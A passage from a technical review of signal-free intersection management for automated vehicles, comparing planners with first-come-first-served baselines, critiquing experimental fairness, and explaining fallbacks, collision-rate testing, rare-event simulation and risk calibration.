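Even a good reservation system loses time when it switches between roads. *Cyclic Modulation Control of Multi-Conflict Connected Automated Traffic* (2026) explains that a car needs a longer gap behind a car that crosses its path than behind one it is following, because a crossing collision is more severe. Grouping cars from the same road makes the longer gap less frequent. As an invented example, suppose two equally busy roads meet at a single conflict point, and the gaps are 2 seconds for crossing and 1 second for following. If cars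 arrive at random, first-come-first-served switches roads for half of them, so the average gap is 1.5 seconds. If cars from each road cross in groups of ten, the average falls to 1.1 seconds.

A stricter risk bound makes this difference larger. If it lengthens the crossing gap to 2.5 seconds and leaves the following gap alone, the flow in cars per minute changes as follows:

| Order | 2 s crossing gap | 2.5 s crossing gap | Loss |
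|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 40 | 34 | 14% |
| Groups of ten | 55 | 52 | 4% |

A strict bound therefore reduces throughput less for a planner that can group cars than for FCFS. But waiting time grows in proportion to group size, so small groups or none are better in light traffic.

The shape of the intersection matters too. *Comparison of Cooperative Driving Strategies for CAVs at Signal-Free Intersections* (Xu, Cassandras and colleagues, 2020) compared four ways of choosing the crossing order. Plain FCFS ranks cars by when they enter the control zone, which works badly if the zone extends further along one road than another. At 10 m/s, a car that enters 300 metres away needs 30 seconds to reach the intersection. A car that enters a second later on a 100-metre approach needs only 10, but has to wait about 20 seconds for the first. A modified version that ranks cars by their distance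 from the intersection did much better at lopsided intersections and about the same elsewhere.

The other two strategies search for a better order. Dynamic resequencing puts each new arrival in the best place in the existing order, and Monte Carlo tree search keeps revising the whole order. Tree search gave the shortest travel times and resequencing used the least energy. Xu, Cassandras and colleagues recommend tree search if there is enough computing time, and resequencing otherwise.

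How much the order matters also depends on traffic. *Optimal Cooperative Driving at Signal-Free Intersections with Polynomial-Time Complexity* (2021) tested between 5 and 24 vehicles placed at random around an intersection. Its planner matched the total passing time of an exhaustive search, which became impractical above 18 vehicles. The planner's advantage over FCFS was largest with many vehicles, because almost any order works when there are few vehicles to conflict with one another.

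FCFS also ignores who is waiting. *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* gives the example of an ambulance stuck at the back of the queue. A road with more lanes gets a larger share of the intersection because more cars can request reservations at once, and a single car from a side road can break up a group of cars on the main road. *LIDSA* (2026) similarly criticizes reservation systems for ignoring intent and priority, and replaces them with right-of-way decisions that account for both.

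### At most a doubling

Khonji and colleagues compared their chance-constrained planner with FCFS in the same simulations that gave the throughput figures in the previous section. Their FCFS manager uses the planner's own risk calculation instead of tiles and buffers. The first two rows give FCFS throughput in vehicles per minute, and the others divide the throughput of the one-step planner by that of FCFS with the same actions:

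| | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCFS, two actions | 82 | 82 | 82 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| FCFS, three actions | 83 | 84 | 94 | 96 | 97 | 103 |
| Ratio, two actions | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.90 | 1.94 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Ratio, three actions | 1.42 | 1.46 | 1.66 | 1.64 | 1.70 | 1.60 |

At the strictest bound, the planner handles 1.3 to 1.4 times as many vehicles as FCFS, but the ratio falls to 1.16 when the planner looks three steps ahead. The largest ratio in the experiment is 2.0, for a two-step planner with a 15% bound. The abstract lists the improvement as "up to 200%", which would normally mean a tripling, but the text and results support only a doubling. Since a 15% bound is far too loose for a road, 1.3 to 1.4 is the more useful figure.

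With two actions, loosening the bound from 0.01% to 15% lets the planner pass 52 more vehicles a minute, but FCFS only one more. The four-car example suggests that FCFS is limited here by its order of crossing. If the north and east cars set off together, their risk of colliding might be 40%, so none of the six bounds lets them go together, and a strict queue needs four turns at every bound. The planner can skip the east car and look for one whose risk is within the bound. Loosening the bound gives the planner more combinations to choose from, but it helps a strict queue only if the next car in line becomes acceptable.

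A third action, the slow turn, gives the next car another way to fit in. With it, FCFS throughput does change with the bound, rising by 24% over the range.

### How fair the comparison was

The comparison used the same risk bound Δ for both methods, but Δ covers all vehicles over one plan for the planner and each action by each vehicle for FCFS. If eight cars set off in the same second, FCFS may allow up to eight times the planner's total risk. This favours FCFS, as Khonji and colleagues acknowledge.

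Comparing across columns avoids the problem. With a 0.01% bound on the whole plan, the one-step planner handles 110 vehicles a minute with two actions and 118 with three. FCFS with a 15% bound on each action handles 83 and 103. The planner handles 33% and 15% more vehicles, although its bound is 1,500 times smaller and covers the whole plan. All five versions of the planner handle more vehicles than FCFS in this comparison, though the two-step version with three actions leads by only 2 a minute.

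The comparison may also be unfair to FCFS in how it handles the queue. Khonji and colleagues don't describe how their version treats the cars behind a rejected one. The flat results suggest a strict queue, which is a weaker baseline than Dresner and Stone's protocol, which kept delays below about a second in traffic of up to roughly 150 vehicles a minute. Dresner and Stone simulated an intersection with twelve approach lanes instead of eight, and only a tenth of the cars turned, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they make 83 look low. A version of FCFS that checks cars in order of arrival and admits every one that fits within the bound would be easy to add and could close much of the gap.

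The lack of collision counts also limits this comparison. If FCFS leaves most of its allowance unused, as the flat row suggests, it probably has fewer collisions than the planner at loose bounds. The doubling at 15% would then be partly due to the planner taking more risk. The paper names traffic signals as a second benchmark, but the throughput table has no row for them.

Because both methods use the same risk calculation, the ratios measure the benefit of choosing the order and can't show whether a chance constraint is better than a fixed buffer. To measure both effects, a designer would need to test order of arrival and optimised order, each with a fixed buffer and with a chance constraint. The closest evidence on whether a chance constraint is better comes from Bai and colleagues, whose negotiating planner had fewer collisions and shorter passing times when it modelled uncertainty.

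### Baselines in recent work

FCFS remains a common baseline for planners that learn by trial and error. Dong and Guo (2025), in *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections*, trained a controller to choose each car's acceleration, with a neural network that predicts collision risk as part of its reward. They used traffic data from Colorado Springs and compared it with FCFS and an earlier learned method:

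| Method | Average wait | Average queue | Collisions per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCFS | 199 s | 8.5 | 0 |
| Earlier learned method | 62 s | 6.4 | 0.19% |
| Learned with risk prediction | 51 s | 4.6 | 0.1% |

The learned controller cut the average wait by 74.5%, but it had one collision per 1,000 vehicles, about 1,000 times the human rate, while FCFS had none. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the learned controller would still be faster at the same level of safety. The version of FCFS tested is also slow, since it gives right of way to whichever car reaches the stop line first and makes no reservations in advance. An average wait of more than three minutes suggests that traffic exceeded its capacity, in which case the average mostly reflects how long the simulation ran.

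Mertens and Buchholz (2025), in *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic*, chose their baselines more carefully. They simulated 13 real locations with a mixture of connected and human-driven vehicles, and tested an optimised order, a faster learned rule and order of arrival. They also included a baseline with no manoeuvre planning, in which each connected car learns which others won't cross its path. A car that doesn't know another's route has to assume their paths will cross, and may give way unnecessarily. Without this baseline, the benefit of knowing routes would have been attributed to better planning. They report significant gains once 40% of vehicles cooperate.

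*Energy-efficient Merging of Connected and Automated Vehicles using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) calls first-come-first-served (FCFS) "quite efficient" in itself and probably much better than human drivers. When the FCFS cars controlled only their speed, each slowdown spread backwards through the traffic. In the comparison, they therefore controlled their acceleration, with the same limits as the new method.

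Other recent studies use traffic lights as the baseline. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025), learned control raised network throughput from 622 vehicles per 500 seconds to between 690 and 745, a gain of 11% to 20%. It reduced average delay from 47 seconds to between 16 and 26, so the improvement looks several times larger when measured by delay.

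### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. Compare methods at the same realised collision rate. Adjust each method's bound, buffer or gap until all of them collide equally often, then compare throughput and delay.

2. Give every method the same manoeuvres and acceleration limits. In Khonji and colleagues' results at a 15% bound, adding a slow turn raises FCFS throughput from 83 to 103 vehicles a minute. Comparing a three-action planner with a two-action FCFS would credit the planner with that gain.

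3. Give every method the same information, including routes, position estimates and their uncertainty. If the new planner needs information that the baseline normally lacks, add a version of the baseline that has it, as Mertens and Buchholz did.

4. Tune the baseline as carefully as the planner. In one of Dresner and Stone's tests, a grid of 3 × 3 tiles caused more delay than one of 2 × 2, because cars going in opposite directions competed for the middle row. In an early version, cars had to keep a constant speed while crossing. A car that had slowed down then occupied its tiles for longer, which slowed the next car even more, until traffic deadlocked. For signals, the baseline should at least respond to traffic. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), a learned controller reduced delay by 46.3% compared with fixed-time lights, but by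 34.4% compared with actuated ones. Those figures imply that simply switching from fixed-time to actuated lights would reduce delay by 18%.

5. Use the same traffic levels as in a sweep of risk bounds, including one that the baseline can't handle. In the same signal study, all three controllers served about 36,225 vehicles in 24 hours, within five vehicles of each other, because all of them could keep up with 25 a minute. Where a method can't keep up, give its capacity and the length of the run as well as the delay.

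6. Report the delay of the worst-served vehicle. Xu, Cassandras and colleagues found that a more efficient order sometimes comes at the cost of fairness, and they added a setting to resequencing that balances the two. With identical arrivals in every simulation, a designer can also subtract each car's wait under FCFS from its wait under the planner. If the average falls by 10 seconds but cars turning left from the side road wait a minute longer, the residents of that road have a reasonable complaint.

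## Checking that actual collisions stay under the bound

The only direct test of a chance constraint is to measure the realised collision rate, which is the share of crossings that end in a collision. This rate can exceed Δ when the planner finds no plan within the bound and has to do something else, or when the probabilities it computes are wrong.

### When no plan meets the bound

A planner that finds no permissible plan still has to send a command a fraction of a second later. *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (2025) notes that it is difficult to guarantee a permissible plan at every step when uncertainty is unbounded. If errors are normally distributed, there is always some chance of one large enough to leave the vehicle without a permissible plan. Ren and colleagues can guarantee one, but only under conditions on how the forecast's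 uncertainty grows.

One option is to let the planner break the constraint at a price. Vitale and colleagues add a slack variable, ξ, to the distance that a car must keep from the one ahead in its lane:

**distance ≥ required distance − ξ, with ξ ≥ 0**

The planner also subtracts M × ξ from its objective, where M is a large constant. If the full distance is achievable, ξ is zero. If not, the planner chooses the plan with the smallest total shortfall.

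Adding slack to the constraint gives the car a plan to follow, but the collision probability may be far above the bound because slack is measured in metres, not probability. With σ = 0.5 m, a bound of one in a million requires a margin of 2.38 m. Half a metre of slack raises the risk to 85 in a million. A designer should convert every nonzero slack back into a probability and count it towards the total risk.

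Vitale and colleagues add slack meant to ensure that the planner always finds a solution, but they apply it only to cars in the same lane. The constraint that keeps crossing cars out of the same conflict area has no slack. The planner could therefore still find no solution if one car is late and the next can't brake in time.

Another option is to halt every car, as Khonji and colleagues do when a vehicle leaves its path. A designer could use the same halt when no plan meets Δ, a case they don't describe. The risk constraint covers only planned manoeuvres, so Δ doesn't apply while the cars brake. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 50 km/h needs 19 metres to stop. If it has just entered a 20-metre conflict area, it stops inside, possibly in another car's path. It would be safer to stop only the cars that can still stop before the line and let the others drive out.

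*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compared stopping with steering in simulated emergencies. An emergency stop avoided 45% of collisions, and steering strategies avoided 81%. Above about 56 km/h, stopping avoided none. A precautionary halt should do better than an emergency stop because it starts earlier, but it still carries some risk.

A stored safe stop gives the strongest guarantee. Brüdigam, Olbrich and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving*, proposed a planner of this kind, and *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) uses a similar one for cars with a blocked view. Each planning cycle works roughly as follows:

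1. Find an efficient plan.
2. Assume that the car carries out the first step of this plan, and look for a backup from there that avoids every place the other vehicles could reach.
3. If there is one, carry out the step and store the backup. If not, follow the backup from the previous cycle.

If the car starts with a backup plan, it will always have one, because each step leaves it with another. *Safe Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2022) proves a general version of this for disturbances of limited size.

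When the car keeps a stopping maneuver stored as a backup, safety depends on the limits assumed for other vehicles' movements, and Δ mainly affects how often the car has to use that backup. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* assumes that other vehicles obey traffic rules, so its guarantee doesn't cover a driver who runs a stop sign.

The guarantee also requires a gap long enough for the worst case, because once car A enters B's lane, its only safe backup is to finish the turn. If B can arrive up to 3 seconds early, A needs the 6-second gap calculated earlier, compared with 4.9 seconds under a 1% bound. But a bound near the human crash rate already requires 6.7 seconds, so at that level the stored stop doesn't lengthen the gap A needs.

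The comparison planner that Xu and colleagues tested had a much weaker fallback because it repeated its last workable command without checking it against the new situation. Following the rest of its last complete plan would probably have been safer. If the software has merely run out of time, *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) suggests checking its last unfinished plan separately and using it if any violations are within set tolerances.

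### When a stricter bound backfires

A strict bound makes each accepted plan safer but leaves more crossings without a plan. If the fallback is poor, the total risk can rise. The table uses invented figures and assumes that accepted plans use the whole bound:

| Risk bound for a crossing | Crossings without a plan | Total risk if 10% of fallbacks end in a collision | Total risk if 1% do |
|---|---|---|---|
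| 1% | 0.1% | 1.01% | 1.00% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 0.21% | 0.03% |

With the poor fallback, tightening the bound from 0.1% to 0.01% makes the intersection more dangerous. With the better one, every tightening helps.

In their August 2025 sweep, Bai and colleagues ran 500 simulations with 20 vehicles at each bound and counted 4, 2 and 3 collisions at bounds of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. They attributed the slight rise at the strictest bound to missing solutions, but 2 and 3 is the most even split possible for five collisions, so it is no evidence that the two bounds differ in safety. Even the rise from 2 to 5 across all four traffic levels is weak evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur 45% of the time if the two bounds were equally safe. Reliably distinguishing a collision rate of 0.4% from one of 0.6% would take about 20,000 runs at each bound.

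Their explanation could still be right, but they don't report how often the planner had no solution or what the vehicles did then. Results from Xu and colleagues' comparison planner give the explanation some support. When the other car turned right, the planner had no solution in 4% of cycles and never collided. When the other car went straight or turned left, it had no solution in 17% to 19% of cycles and collided in 11% to 16% of trials. However, a car turning right also stays out of the way, which makes both collisions and cycles without a solution less likely.

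Chance can't easily explain why collisions fell so little. The bound was cut by a factor of 100, from 0.01 to 0.0001. If collisions had fallen by the same factor, 500 runs with 20 vehicles would have produced 0.04 collisions on average, and the probability of three or more would have been about one in 100,000. So some of these collisions probably have a cause that a wider margin doesn't address.

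Missing solutions are one possible explanation. Another is that the planner's minimum distance between cars is half a metre too short to rule out contact at the corners. With σ = 0.5 m, this shortfall could raise the risk of corner contact at the strictest bound from 0.01% to about 0.3%. These runs also planned vehicles in batches of two, so their results aren't directly comparable with the 5% collision rate at a bound of 0.1.

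### How many runs a check needs

If each run has a probability p of a collision, the probability that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when n × p is about 3. After n clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the collision rate is therefore

**3 / n**

A single collision raises the number of runs needed by more than half:

| Rate to rule out | Runs needed with no collisions | Runs needed with one collision |
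|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

If 500 runs produce no collisions, they show only that the collision rate is below 0.6%. Xu and colleagues' own system had no collisions in 100 trials, which shows only that its rate is below 3%, or three times the risk threshold it used.

All 10,000 vehicles in Vitale and colleagues' simulation kept the minimum distance of 8 m. That puts an upper limit of 0.03% per vehicle on the rate of violations, which is 300 times the human crash rate. The simulation contains many more time steps than vehicles, but neighbouring steps share most of their position error and don't count as separate tests.

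At a real intersection with 14,000 vehicles a day, showing that the rate is below one collision per million vehicles takes 214 days without a collision. If one happens, it takes 339 days.

A planner can fail such a test even if it is safe enough. If its true collision rate is half the bound, it has only a 22% chance of completing the smallest test without a collision. A larger test that allows some collisions is less likely to fail this planner. For a bound of 0.01%, a test of 195,000 runs with at most 12 collisions gives the same confidence, and this planner passes it about 80% of the time.

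The runs also have to differ from one another. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that the rates reflect real-world results. In one case it describes, only 4 of 52 scenarios were distinct. The other 48 differed from them only in objects that didn't affect how the vehicle drove, so the set was closer to 4 tests than 52.

Even varied runs can share a cause of failure. Suppose all of a planner's collisions happen on the one day in 100 when satellite positioning is poor. A 30-day test then has a 74% chance of including no such day, in which case it will record no collisions however many cars cross.

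### Finding rare collisions sooner

Ordinary random simulation is slow because almost every run ends without a collision. According to *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019), measuring a probability of 0.1% to within 1% of its value takes 10 million samples. Importance sampling, mentioned earlier for checking a single path, needs far fewer. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied it to cars that cut in front of an automated vehicle.

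If B is due in 6.8 seconds in the running example, the chance that it arrives before A clears the lane is about one in a million. Ordinary sampling needs 100 million draws to measure this to within 10%. Importance sampling draws B's arrival times around 3 seconds, when A clears the lane, so about half of the draws end in a collision. Each collision gets a weight equal to the real probability density at that arrival time divided by the density used for the draw. The weight is 0.000013 for an arrival at exactly 3 seconds. Draws without a collision count as zero. The average over all draws estimates the collision probability, and about 550 draws are enough to measure it to within 10%.

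Subset simulation splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. It needs a continuous measure of danger. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses the shortest time-to-collision in each run. For A's turn, the measure could be the time A has to spare when it clears the lane. The computer simulates 1,000 turns and keeps the closest 10%, in which A has less than 2.8 seconds to spare. It generates new turns by slightly varying these, keeps the closest 10% again, and repeats. The cut-off falls to 1.9, 1.3, 0.8 and 0.4 seconds, then to zero, which is a collision. Multiplying the 10% from each of the six stages gives an estimated collision probability of one in a million per turn, after about 6,000 simulations.

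*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of industrial testing, reports that practitioners already use similar methods but find them hard to use when a scenario has many variables. An intersection with 20 cars has far more variables than A's turn.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two of these methods to a commercial self-driving truck system and found rare failures where ordinary random testing found none. A statistical analysis then identified patterns of sensor noise common to the failures.

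Finding failures is easier than measuring how often they happen. If the sampling rarely reaches one kind of failure, the estimate can look precise and still be much too low. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) offers an estimator whose accuracy is guaranteed, at a stated confidence, for a finite number of samples. No estimator can correct for a danger missing from the simulation. For example, if A's sensors sometimes fail to detect B but the simulation leaves this out, varying B's arrival time won't reveal the collisions it causes.

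### Why computed and realised risk differ

Large errors are often more common than a normal distribution predicts, and leaving them out of the data, as Khonji and colleagues did with tracking errors above 1 metre, makes this worse. Suppose that errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 m in 99% of runs and 1.5 m in the other 1%, perhaps because of a worn tyre. After the exclusion, a fitted normal distribution still has a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and the planner sets its margin accordingly:

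| Risk bound | Margin | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.38 m | 10.3% |
| 1% | 0.70 m | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.93 m | 0.37% |
| 0.01% | 1.12 m | 0.24% |
| One in a million | 1.43 m | 0.17% |

The error is harmless at a 10% bound, but at a bound of one in a million, the true risk is 1,700 times the bound. The risk calculation can therefore look accurate in a test at a loose bound and still fail badly at the bounds needed on real roads.

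Without a collision count, Khonji and colleagues' throughput results don't show whether leaving large errors out of the path distributions mattered. If each repetition of their simulation had covered one minute of traffic, the 1% bound would have allowed up to 180 collisions in 300 repetitions, and the 0.01% bound about 2. A collision count would have usefully tested the risk calculation at the 1% bound but shown little at 0.01%. The simulated cars would also have needed to make those large errors.

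Wrong predictions can also cause collisions, and an average collision rate can hide the situations in which they happen. When Xu and colleagues' system treated position measurements as nearly perfect, all 5 collisions came from the 35 trials in which the other car drove straight. None of their planners collided with a car turning right, so simulating a larger share of right turns would have lowered every collision rate without making any planner safer.

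*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* compares computed and realised risk directly, for a simulated robot among pedestrians with a 5% bound at each time step. The experiment deliberately misstated the uncertainty in the robot's position and in the pedestrians' forecast movements. These are the results for the densest crowd:

| Position uncertainty | Forecast uncertainty | Average computed risk | Time steps in collision | Runs that reached the goal |
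|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Too small | 0.09% | 4.8% | 88% |
| Too large | Too small | 0.04% | 5.3% | 47% |
| Too small | Too large | 1.6% | 4.1% | 95% |
| Too large | Too large | 0.8% | 4.8% | 67% |

The computed risk was too low in every case, by a factor of between 2.5 and more than 100. The paper attributes the fall in success from 95% to 67% to probability dilution caused by overstating both uncertainties. But overstating the position uncertainty also reduced success, from 88% to 47%, when the forecast uncertainty was too small, so success can fall without both being overstated. The setting that overstated the position uncertainty may also have worsened the robot's position estimate.

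The paper scores the computed risks with the Brier score and log loss, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the computed probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. It is a poor guide when collisions are rare. When both uncertainties were too small, the Brier score was 0.047, and a planner that always computed a risk of zero would have scored 0.048. Log loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. It was 1.04 in the same case, while a constant estimate of 4.8% would have scored 0.19.

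A simpler check is to add up the computed risks for the time steps the vehicle actually drove. The total should be close to the number of those steps spent in collision.

A designer can test the covariance without waiting for collisions. For each position record, the designer divides the squared error along each of the ellipse's two main axes by the stated variance in that direction, then adds the two results. If the stated normal distribution is right, the average is 2 and only 1% of the values exceed 9.2. A higher average means that the stated variances are too small for the actual errors. An average near 2 with too many values above 9.2 suggests that large errors are more common than the normal distribution predicts. Thousands of position records can be collected in hours, whereas thousands of near-misses could take years.

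Conditions can also change after the test. If a designer sets a margin for a 0.01% risk on dry roads and rain doubles σ, the risk rises to 3.1%, about 300 times the bound. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a robust form of conformal prediction to address cases in which other road users behave differently from those in the recorded data. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* sets margins for the vehicle's own movements, which would need new recordings for wet roads.

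### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The planner often finds no solution | Margins too wide for the road, or vehicles already crossing with a risk above Δ | Better position estimates, more choice of speeds, a stored safe stop |
| Collisions follow cycles without a solution | A poor fallback, such as repeating the last command | A stored safe stop, or the rest of the last complete plan |
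| Slack is often above zero | Required distances that vehicles can't keep | Convert slack into risk, and admit vehicles later |
| Collisions rise at the strictest bound | Chance, or more frequent use of the fallback | Test whether chance explains the rise, then compare the share of cycles without a solution |
| Collisions stop falling as the bound tightens | Large errors missing from the data, missing manoeuvres, or wrong vehicle dimensions | Restore excluded runs, and inspect each remaining collision |
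| Far fewer collisions than Δ allows | A loose probability bound, or one overlap counted many times | Sample whole paths before loosening Δ |
| More collisions than the computed risks add up to | Overconfident position estimates or forecasts | Re-estimate covariances from recorded errors, or use conformal margins |
| Computed risk falls as the sensors get worse | Probability dilution | Use the half-plane bound, and don't inflate covariances as a precaution |
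| Clean simulations but collisions on the road | Too few runs, runs that are too similar, or dangers missing from the simulation | Rare-event testing, more varied scenarios, and road data |
| Collisions cluster in rain or on certain days | Changed conditions, or errors that many vehicles share | Separate margins for those conditions, and tests that include them |
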